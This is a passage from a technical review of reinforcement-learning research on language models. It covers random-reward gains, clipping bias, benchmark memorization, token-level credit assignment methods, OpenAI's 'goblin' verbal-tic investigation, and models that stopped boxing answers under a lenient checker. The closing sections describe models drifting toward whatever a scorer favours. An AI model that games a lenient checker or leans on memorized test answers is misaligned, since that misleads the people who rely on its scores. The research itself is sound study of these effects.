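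| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The February 2026 revision repeats the figures for correct and random rewards. The coin toss is the only clean control among the unusual rewards. The box reward favours a format, and Shao and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

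The probability of reward hardly mattered. Randomly rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of rollouts eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 contain any reward, and when a group has one rewarded rollout, every token in that rollout has an advantage of +3.9.

The gains did not extend to all models or tests. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models were released, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little unless the rewards were correct.

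### Reasoning written as code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up its output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Training on rewards for correct answers also raised the share at first, but it then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

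Some other models also wrote code often, but their answers tended to be worse when they did. The last column shows the results when Shao and colleagues made an untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% | +15.0 |
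| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 53% | 17% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 37% | −21.6 |

During training on random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code rose from 65% to 95.6%. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to the model's score, or half of the total gain. The rest must have other sources, one of which may be less repetition, since a reward for avoiding repeated strings also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

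The forced opening is weaker evidence for the value of code than it seems, because this model is extremely sensitive to its prompt. When Shao and colleagues put a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, nearly as large a gain as random rewards produced. Other Latin passages did not always help, but the model evidently performed well below its existing ability with the standard prompt.

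Code reasoning therefore falls between the cases described at the start. It probably helped this model find correct answers, but it became more common during training on a random reward that it could not have helped to earn.

### How clipping could favour common habits

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move during the updates on one batch. They made eight updates from each batch of 1,024 rollouts, so clipping could affect the last seven.

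While a token's probability stays within the clipping limits, the upward pushes from lucky rollouts and the downward pushes from unlucky ones cancel on average. Clipping blocks upward pushes when the probability is above the upper limit and downward pushes when it is below the lower limit, so it tends to pull the probability back toward its value at the start of the batch.

This downward pull does not affect very common tokens, because their upper limit is above 1, which no probability can reach. Rare tokens lose more of the probability they gain by chance, so over many batches probability shifts toward the tokens the model already preferred. The lower limit has the opposite effect, as the example of "So" and "Wait" showed, so this explanation holds only if the upper limit has the larger effect. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the sampled tokens did rise with clipping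 and stayed roughly level without it.

They also removed clipping in three ways: by switching it off, by enlarging the batch for each update, and by collecting fewer rollouts at a time. None of these reliably improved accuracy or produced the same rise in the use of code. However, changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With clipping switched off, results varied greatly between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

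Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared how different algorithms behave under random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true gradient, left the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-Math 7B model flat, as theory predicts. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such preference.

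### Doubts about clipping as the cause of the gains

*Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Shao and colleagues' training settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is not decisive evidence against the clipping explanation, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards while a bias from clipping accumulates in one direction. A steady push 17 times smaller than the random one would match its cumulative effect after about 300 (17 × 17) independent repetitions. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation.

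Entropy does not explain the gains either. It fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy improved in some runs of each kind. When the researchers trained the same model on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They define damage as the credit that correct rollouts would get from true rewards minus the credit they get from random ones. For a group of G rollouts with n correct, the expected damage is

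> n × (G − n) / G

In a group of 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are correct. This helps explain why accurate models train more steadily, but not why they improve. Under random rewards, correct rollouts get zero credit on average at every level of accuracy, so the formula measures only the credit that true rewards would have provided. The expected damage is also the same for two correct rollouts as for fourteen. The paper adds that less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers in stronger models, but a reduction in damage does not by itself explain improvement.

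Although these experiments disagree about accuracy, their findings on habits are consistent. Clipped training made models favor what they already tended to write even more strongly, whether or not their answers improved. For a useless habit that is already common, this effect matters more than the accuracy results.

### Memorized test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problems.

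Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They also found that the official chat format lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format.

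If the model had already memorized the answers, its low initial score needs explaining. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. In runs that rewarded wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the problem. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there.

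The neuron experiment is good evidence that this part of the network influences the answers. But for these tests, Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes part of what they set out to show, because a better format or more code could also turn a wrong answer into a right one. They attribute a small improvement on LiveMathBench to format and existing ability, since the same problems improved under correct, wrong and random rewards.

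Contamination also does not predict which models gain. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, gained much less than the larger Qwen model. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training collapsed. This shows that the claim "Llama models do not gain" was too broad, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the paper reports signs of it in both the original Llama and R1.

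### Gains on problems that no model had seen

Mao and colleagues avoided the dispute over MATH-500 by using synthetic arithmetic problems. They took checkpoints from many points in OLMo-2's original training and trained each one on random rewards eight times. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards added 79.5. After a little more training on selected material, including task-focused data, the model started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points.

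Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and supplied most of that average gain. The average effect also varied across twelve later checkpoints, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so some of the positive average could come from chance. These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding of no reliable gain on clean arithmetic, because a method that works in only half of the runs is not reliable.

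In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards.

| Source of the rollouts | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same text, so the difference must come from the weights. The accuracy of the rollouts, which is central to the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, cannot explain this difference. A researcher also cannot predict what training will strengthen just by reading the rollouts.

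Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to prompt a way of responding that random updates can then make more reliable. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become better at producing answers it could already find. They also used the correct answers to pick out the 68.5% result, so it shows what random training can achieve rather than its typical effect.

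*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Prompt recovery, memorization, clipping and chance may well all contribute, in proportions that vary by model.

### Using the control to study a habit

The rise in code shows that a habit can spread widely when the reward has nothing to do with it. A researcher who finds that "Wait" has become more common could therefore train copies of the same starting model on random rewards, with several seeds. If "Wait" spreads just as much in those copies, its growth under correct rewards is poor evidence that it helps. If its frequency doesn't change, "Wait" may still be useless, because correct rewards could spread it through shared weights or a bundled choice. Correct rewards can also reverse what the training rule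 favours, as they did when Qwen2.5-Math-7B went back to reasoning in words.

The control has to use the same model as the experiment it checks, because training on random rewards tends to strengthen whatever habits a model already has. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this means more code, which is correlated with right answers. In OLMo2-7B-SFT, the same tendency would preserve a habit correlated with wrong answers, and a Llama model that never writes code has no coding habit to strengthen. Even two checkpoints of one model, a few billion training tokens apart, can respond differently to the same rollouts and the same random rewards.

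## Estimating each token's credit without training a step grader

Training on random rewards can reveal that a habit spreads without helping, but it does not stop the habit. Giving each token of a rollout its own credit addresses the problem more directly, because training can then reinforce a decisive change of method without also reinforcing the "Hmm" before it. Developers can train a separate model to grade individual steps, but this often requires people to label many steps by hand. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need only the outcome reward and the model itself.

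A perfect method would give an inert token zero credit in every rollout. Under GRPO, that credit already averages zero, but removing the noise around the average would make useless habits drift less by chance. Biased training rules would also no longer directly affect inert tokens, because zero credit stays zero after any division by length. Habits would still spread through shared weights and bundled choices, because the useful behaviour that carries them would rightly earn credit.

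### Sampling continuations from the middle of a rollout

*VinePPO* estimates the value of unfinished text by having the model finish it several times. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a rollout, and the training program splits it into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model writes nine fresh continuations, and the checker scores their answers.
3. The share of correct continuations is the estimated value at that boundary.
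4. Every token in a step gets the change in value from the start of the step to its end.

Suppose that in the bits puzzle, five of nine continuations succeed when started just before the false "20 bits", three of nine when started just after it, and eight of nine when started after the switch to decimal. If the two steps are adjacent, the false one gets a credit of 3/9 − 5/9 = −0.22 and the switch gets 8/9 − 3/9 = +0.56, even though both occur in the same successful rollout. The model does not train on the continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

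This is close to a direct causal measurement, and the estimate is right on average for any number of continuations, but it is noisy. If a step has no effect and the true value is 0.5 before and after it, nine continuations at each boundary give the step a typical credit of 0.24 in either direction. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the final reward instead would give it 0.5 in either direction, so the continuations roughly halve the noise. A useless word inside a useful step also receives that step's credit, although this too averages out over many rollouts.

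*VinePPO* measured values this way on competition mathematics and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90% of the time, while PPO's critic improved to only 65%. The method reached higher accuracy than GRPO and PPO on both school and competition problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds of the time on the larger one. All methods trained on the same number of rollouts, not counting the continuations.

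The number of continuations grows with the length of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues' rollouts averaged 144 sentences. At that length, sampling nine continuations from each sentence, each about half as long as a full rollout on average, would generate as much text as 648 extra rollouts for every rollout the model trains on.

Segment methods reduce this computation by using fewer, longer steps. Tree methods also train on the continuations used to estimate each value. Suppose a shared opening splits into three branches with three endings each, and the branches produce three, one and no correct answers. The opening has a value of 4/9, or 0.44, and the branches get credits of +0.56, −0.11 and −0.44. Singh and colleagues describe two versions: SPO-tree, which uses a tree with three levels, and TreeRL, which starts new branches at tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain.

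### Masking tokens in a finished rollout

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* estimates each token's credit without generating new continuations. It replaces each token of the finished reasoning in turn with a blank padding token, runs the model over the altered text, and compares the probabilities of the possible final answers before and after. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. A version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the whole text and uses a single backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token.

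The training program then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into weights. With the paper's main settings, a token that scores below 0.4 gets a weight equal to its score divided by 0.4. Above that, the weight rises from 1 at a score of 0.4 to 3 at a score of 1. The program then divides the weights by their average, so the rollout's total credit stays the same. For example, in a three-token rollout, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 give weights of 0.25, 1 and 3, which become 0.18, 0.71 and 2.12 after the division. If GRPO gave the rollout an advantage of +1.29, the tokens end up with advantages of +0.23, +0.91 and +2.73.

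The score has no sign, so it shows how much a token changes the answer but not whether the change is towards the correct one. If the false "20 bits" strongly influences the final answer, it gets extra positive credit in a successful rollout.

Masking also leaves the later text in place. In the bits puzzle, if the proposal to convert to decimal were masked, the model could still read the result, 419,430, a few lines later. The proposal would score low even though resampling showed it was decisive. The needless second conversion could also make the figures in the first look unimportant, because the model can still read one copy when the other is masked.

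To check the scores, the researchers took 500 rollouts, replaced single tokens with the model's second choice, and let the model finish the text, always picking its most likely next token. They called a token pivotal if replacing it changed whether the final answer was correct. Both versions of the method ranked more of the pivotal tokens near the top than entropy did. This is a better test than masking because the model rewrites everything after the change, but a single continuation is weak evidence of the overall chance of success.

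Removing credit from low-scoring tokens was not enough on its own. A variant that only suppressed these tokens solved 70.1% of MATH-500, compared with 75.8% under GRPO. A variant that only boosted high-scoring tokens became unstable and fell to 61.3%.

### Re-scoring a rollout under opposite verdicts

Some training methods show a model the correct answer, or a verdict on its work, and use the resulting changes in its token probabilities to judge which tokens were good. He, Wu and Wang (2026) tested this idea on 400 rollouts in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They kept each text fixed and had the model recompute every token's probability twice, once after a note calling the solution correct and flawless and once after a note calling it wrong and incoherent.

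If the changes showed which tokens were good, opposite verdicts should move a token in opposite directions. Most tokens hardly moved under either verdict. Among those that moved under both, 91 to 96% moved in the same direction. The largest changes were in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed.

He and colleagues concluded that the size of the change measures a token's sensitivity to the prompt, and that sensitive tokens should get less credit. Their method takes the larger of the two changes in log-probability, ignoring the sign. Below 0.05 the token keeps its full weight. Above that, the weight falls gradually towards a minimum of 0.8:

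> weight = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10 × (change − 0.05)))

If "Wait" has a probability of 0.20 normally, 0.25 after praise and 0.30 after criticism, the larger change is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the weight is 0.81. The program then rescales the weights to preserve the rollout's total credit, so digits and symbols gain a little credit.

Masking gives sensitive tokens more credit and this weighting gives them less, but the two methods define sensitivity differently. Masking measures how much the answer depends on a token, while He and colleagues measure how much a token depends on a verdict, which is less directly related to what caused the success.

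He and colleagues regard the affected words as largely interchangeable, which is plausible for "So" and "Therefore" but less so for "Wait" and "Therefore". Choosing between the latter two can decide whether the model checks its work at all, and Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt had a large effect on the answer. The training results are also ambiguous. Giving sensitive tokens up to 20% less credit improved on GRPO, but so did giving them up to 20% more, though by a smaller margin. Reductions of up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. The words evidently have some use, even though mildly reducing their credit helps.

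### Surprise and uncertainty as clues

The most readily available source of information is the model's own probabilities, which training already computes. Several methods give more credit to tokens at points of high entropy, where the model spread its probability over many possible tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* argues that entropy can be just as high for choices of style. The choice between "Hmm" and "Okay" may have higher entropy than the choice of the right formula, and extra credit then adds noise to a choice that does not matter.

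Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, look for surprising tokens instead. They argue that a token the model considered very unlikely, at a point where it was confident about what should come next, is often a slip, such as a broken formula or a scrap of unrelated text. Their method, tail-aware credit calibration, reduces the credit of such tokens in successful rollouts and leaves failed rollouts unchanged. With their default settings, the rule simplifies to:

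> threshold = 0.01 × e^(−entropy)
>
> weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × (token's probability / threshold), for tokens below the threshold

If the model was confident, with an entropy of 0.2, the threshold is 0.0082 and a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps 21% of its credit. If the model was very unsure, with an entropy of 3, the threshold is 0.0005 and the same token keeps all of its credit. On average, only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful rollouts lost any credit.

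However, rarity doesn't reliably indicate uselessness. A habit that the model already writes 20% of the time never falls below the threshold, so the method does nothing about it. The method could stop a new quirk from becoming common, but it would also slow the learning of a rare good idea.

The method also introduces a bias. Suppose a rare token has no effect on success and half of all rollouts succeed, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the token keeps 21% of its positive credit and all of its negative credit, its average advantage is 0.5 × 0.21 − 0.5 = −0.40, whereas ordinary GRPO would give an average of zero. The method therefore makes rare inert tokens rarer but doesn't affect common ones, so it should help reduce stray garbage but not habits that are already established.

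### Counting which words appear in correct rollouts

*KTAE* (2025) compares the rollouts that GRPO has already sampled. For each token, it counts how many correct and incorrect rollouts contain it, calculates how strongly the token is associated with success, and combines the result with the ordinary advantage. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and the word "decimal" appears in all three correct ones and one wrong one:

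| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "decimal" | 3 | 1 |
| Does not contain it | 0 | 4 |

If the word had nothing to do with success, there would be a 4/56, or 7%, chance that all three correct rollouts contained it. That would be fairly good evidence for one word chosen in advance, but each group contains hundreds of different words. Among 560 unrelated words that each appear in three of the eight rollouts, about ten would by chance appear in exactly the three correct ones.

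More rollouts would reduce these accidents, but they would not show whether a word associated with success helps cause it. The useless "Easy" from the earlier example appears more often in successes, yet GRPO's average push on it is zero. Counting words across whole rollouts ignores the text that came before each word, so a bonus for words associated with success would systematically strengthen "Easy". A method designed to find key tokens could therefore create a hitchhiking habit that plain GRPO would not reinforce on average.

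### Letting credit fade with distance

An eligibility trace, an older idea from reinforcement learning, is a record of recent choices that fades over time. Each token starts with a trace of 1, which training multiplies by lambda at every later token. When the estimated chance of success changes, each earlier token gets credit for the change in proportion to its remaining trace. With a critic, this produces the same advantages as PPO's lambda-weighted sum.

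GRPO-lambda, a 2025 method cited by Lou and colleagues, carries credit backwards in this way. But GRPO has no critic to estimate the change in value at each token, so that estimate has to come from elsewhere. If the value changes only when the reward arrives at the end, each token's credit depends only on its distance from the end. In the bits puzzle, with an advantage of +1 and lambda at 0.5, the final answer gets 1, the needless recheck 0.5, the switch to decimal 0.25, the false "20 bits" 0.125 and the opening "Hmm" about 0.06.

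"Hmm" gets little credit here only because it comes first. The recheck contributed nothing but gets twice as much credit as the decisive step. A plain trace would therefore shift undeserved credit from the start of a response to the end, favouring habits such as restating the answer. A trace can identify causes only as accurately as the value estimates it uses.

### Gains in accuracy over GRPO

Most of the reported gains from methods that don't train a step grader are between 1.7 and 3.2 points. These gains are averages over different sets of mathematics tests, plus two science tests for tail-aware calibration, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

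| Method | Models | Average gain over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Masking each token | Three Qwen2.5 models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| Noise and one backward pass | The same three | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Opposite verdicts | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| Tail-aware calibration | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| Association with success (*KTAE*) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.7 |

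The last figure comes from the comparison in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping*, which took some of the scores from the original *KTAE* paper.

Two control experiments suggest that the choice of tokens matters. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping*, random token weights gave no gain. Lou and colleagues reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens, at the same rate and by the same amounts as in their method, and the average score fell to 27.0, compared with 28.6 for GRPO and 31.7 for the full method. The token scores therefore contain useful information, but it need not be about which tokens caused the outcome, since a rule that keeps garbage text out of training can raise accuracy without identifying the decisive steps.

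The methods also differ in speed. With every token masked, the update stage took 4.2 times as long as GRPO's, and the version with one backward pass took 1.4 times as long. Tail-aware calibration adds almost no time.

### What the same computing power buys

Singh and colleagues tested whether finer credit is worth the extra compute. They made 1,668 training runs on six small models, having chosen the main comparisons in writing beforehand. A dense reward gives different parts of a rollout different credit. Their main dense reward is a version of the continuation method that cuts each rollout at five fixed points and samples four continuations from each cut.

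A rough calculation shows why this takes so many tokens. Each rollout has 20 continuations that average about half its length, so together they add ten rollouts' worth of text. Continuations should then make up ten elevenths, or 91%, of all generated tokens, which is what Singh and colleagues measured. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the dense reward made 50.

The comparison therefore depends on what the researchers hold equal. The figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics.

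| Held equal | Dense reward compared with GRPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |
| Training time | −7.8 |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because computers can generate many continuations at once, and the model does not train on them. Taking one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

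In another study, Singh and colleagues allowed longer answers and trained with each of four dense rewards for as long as GRPO took to use up its token budget. None beat GRPO. A variant modelled on *VinePPO* and one with a single continuation per cut came closest. Each finished 1.1 points behind, though the single-continuation variant's gap could be due to chance. A variant adapted from the tree methods, which also trained on its continuations, finished 5.2 points behind because its updates took so long.

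The token credits pointed the updates in a good direction. Singh and colleagues removed the part of each update that GRPO could have produced by reweighting whole rollouts, then compared the rest with a separate estimate of the best direction for improving accuracy. The cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It fell to about zero when they shuffled the credits among the tokens of each rollout. But when they gave the dense reward a heavy weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points below GRPO's after the same number of updates, even though the direction remained good.

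GRPO performs better at equal compute because ordinary rollouts also reduce noise. Ten extra rollouts can test a useful step in new contexts and on new problems, and the updates to useless tokens come closer to canceling out as rollouts accumulate. Spending the same compute on continuations makes the credit in one rollout more precise, but training then discards the continuations.

Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards with equal compute only on Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. Most of these runs limited solutions to 380 tokens, and others to 768. The 380-token limit truncated 73% of the model's attempts at the start of training, so every run partly trained the model to finish in time. The fixed cuts do not follow the boundaries between reasoning steps, and the variants differ from the published methods they adapt. *VinePPO*, for example, started from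 models already fine-tuned on the task.

Longer tasks could make finer credit more or less worthwhile. One reward spread over tens of thousands of tokens is noisier, which makes finer credit more valuable, but continuations from the middle of such a task take more compute. The study does not test masking, opposite verdicts, tail-aware calibration or word counts, none of which needs continuations. Singh and colleagues did try a simple critic that predicts values from the model's internal state. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

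### Accuracy is not a count of habits

A model can solve more problems and still open every answer with "Hmm", so higher accuracy does not show that it has fewer useless habits. *VinePPO*, *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* and He and colleagues evaluate their methods mainly by accuracy, and none reports how often a phrase or needless step appears after training with the new method compared with GRPO.

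Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful rollouts during the first 50 updates of ordinary GRPO. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint, which shows that mistakes keep receiving positive credit. They don't report this count for their own method, so its gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to fewer such errors.

The best evidence concerns needless tool use. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge a picture. The model gives a short answer just before it uses the tool and another after it has reasoned about the result. If both answers are right, the tool call was redundant, so the method gives the code and the reasoning after it no credit for the correct final answer. If a right answer turns wrong, the method assigns blame to the code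 and the later reasoning, but not to the reasoning before the call.

During training, the average response shrank from about 720 tokens to 640, while under standard GRPO it barely changed. Feng and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to crop only when it expects a crop to help. That fits how the method assigns credit, but length is indirect evidence, because a model can also save tokens by writing shorter explanations. In other experiments, finer credit made responses longer. Under He and colleagues' method, they grew from about 10,000 tokens to 11,500, while GRPO's stayed between 9,500 and 10,000. Lou and colleagues also report longer responses. Neither result shows whether the extra text was useful.

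A direct test would take a phrase that resampling has shown has no effect on the outcome, train some copies of a model with GRPO and others with credit estimated from sampled continuations, and count the phrase in both over several seeds. If its frequency varied widely under GRPO but stayed near its starting level with the finer credit, noise in the credit was probably spreading it. If it rose equally under both methods, a better estimate of each token's credit would not help, and shared weights or a bundled choice would be the more likely cause.

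## Verbal tics and formatting habits

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the few published accounts of training that count how often a verbal habit occurs and trace it to a particular reward. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the report follows the habit through several versions of ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

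After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after an increase of that size, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

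GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in creature words, which were now especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, called for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

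A prompt that asks for playfulness could alone explain some of this gap, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

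The company then tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

### Three stages with different causes

The first stage seems to reflect scorer preference. Like the headings in the earlier example, creature words tended to come with higher scores, so training probably made them more likely on average. The reward graded style rather than a final answer, and the word "goblin" seems to have helped earn it, so this is not a pure case of an outcome reward strengthening a token that had no effect on the reward.

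The audit leaves some doubt about what the reward favoured. Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, the word "goblin" may have appeared in high-scoring responses without raising their scores. Researchers could test this by replacing the creature words in finished responses with plain ones and scoring the responses again. OpenAI does not report such a test, though it concludes that it had rewarded metaphors with creatures particularly highly.

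Use of "goblin" grew by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt, as one would expect if the model relied on much the same weights in both settings. If training raises the raw score of a rare word by 0.7 whether or not the prompt is there, the word becomes about twice as likely in both settings. It might go from 1 in 100 responses to 1 in 50 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 without it. However, some other part of training could have raised both rates together. An otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the rise was due to transfer.

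Reusing the model's own text also amplified the habit. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Imitation strengthens every token of an example, so a response chosen for its clear explanation also reinforces the word "goblin" if it appears there. This stage most closely resembles genetic hitchhiking, because the text is copied in blocks. In its report, OpenAI does not say how it selected the examples or how much they added to the habit. If it selected them using a score that was higher for responses mentioning goblins, scorer preference also contributed at this stage.

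The same search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Commentators have drawn lessons about AI systems' goals from the goblin tic, but these measurements cover only word use.

### GPT-5.5 and later models

Mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Retiring a personality does not change a model's weights, so the drop reflects how much the prompt had contributed and is not evidence that the model had lost the habit. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

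These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The prompt could not explain this increase because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but transfer or reuse could.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the goblin references in early testing. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the goblin references.

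TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) lists references to goblins that ChatGPT made in May during one long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." These show that the habit had survived, but not how common it was. A model may also repeat a word because it is already in the conversation.

The company's report ends with GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether the changes to the reward and the data worked. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that a September note from the company on GPT-6 Sol and Luna addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing. The note gives selected examples but no rates.

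### Models that stopped boxing their answers

A smaller case is easier to interpret because a program gave the reward. When Singh and colleagues used a lenient checker that also accepted unboxed answers, some models gradually stopped using boxes. The researchers regularly scored the models with both this checker and a strict one that required boxes, and counted an evaluation as drifted if the lenient score was more than 10 percentage points higher. In the most extreme case, a 4-billion-parameter model finished at 81.4% under the lenient checker and 0.4% under the strict one.

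The table gives the results for ordinary GRPO in the three settings where drift was most common. Each cell shows the number of drifted evaluations, then the number of runs that had drifted at the end.

| Setting | Lenient checker as reward | Strict checker as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems | 16 of 204; 2 of 12 runs | 0 of 204; 0 of 12 runs |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the usual training | 33 of 396; 2 of 12 runs | 0 of 792; 0 of 24 runs |
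| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the learning rate | 49 of 408; 5 of 24 runs | 0 of 408; 0 of 24 runs |

Even when the lenient checker did the scoring, accuracy under the strict reward was 0.8 points higher in the first setting, which could easily be chance, and 2.3 points higher in the second.

Singh and colleagues identify a cause for only some of the drift. Their early experiments included a term that reduced the credit for correct answers that were longer than others in their group. Two of the three Qwen3-4B runs with this term stopped boxing their answers, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the term. This is an example of scorer preference, because leaving out the box is one way to shorten a correct answer.

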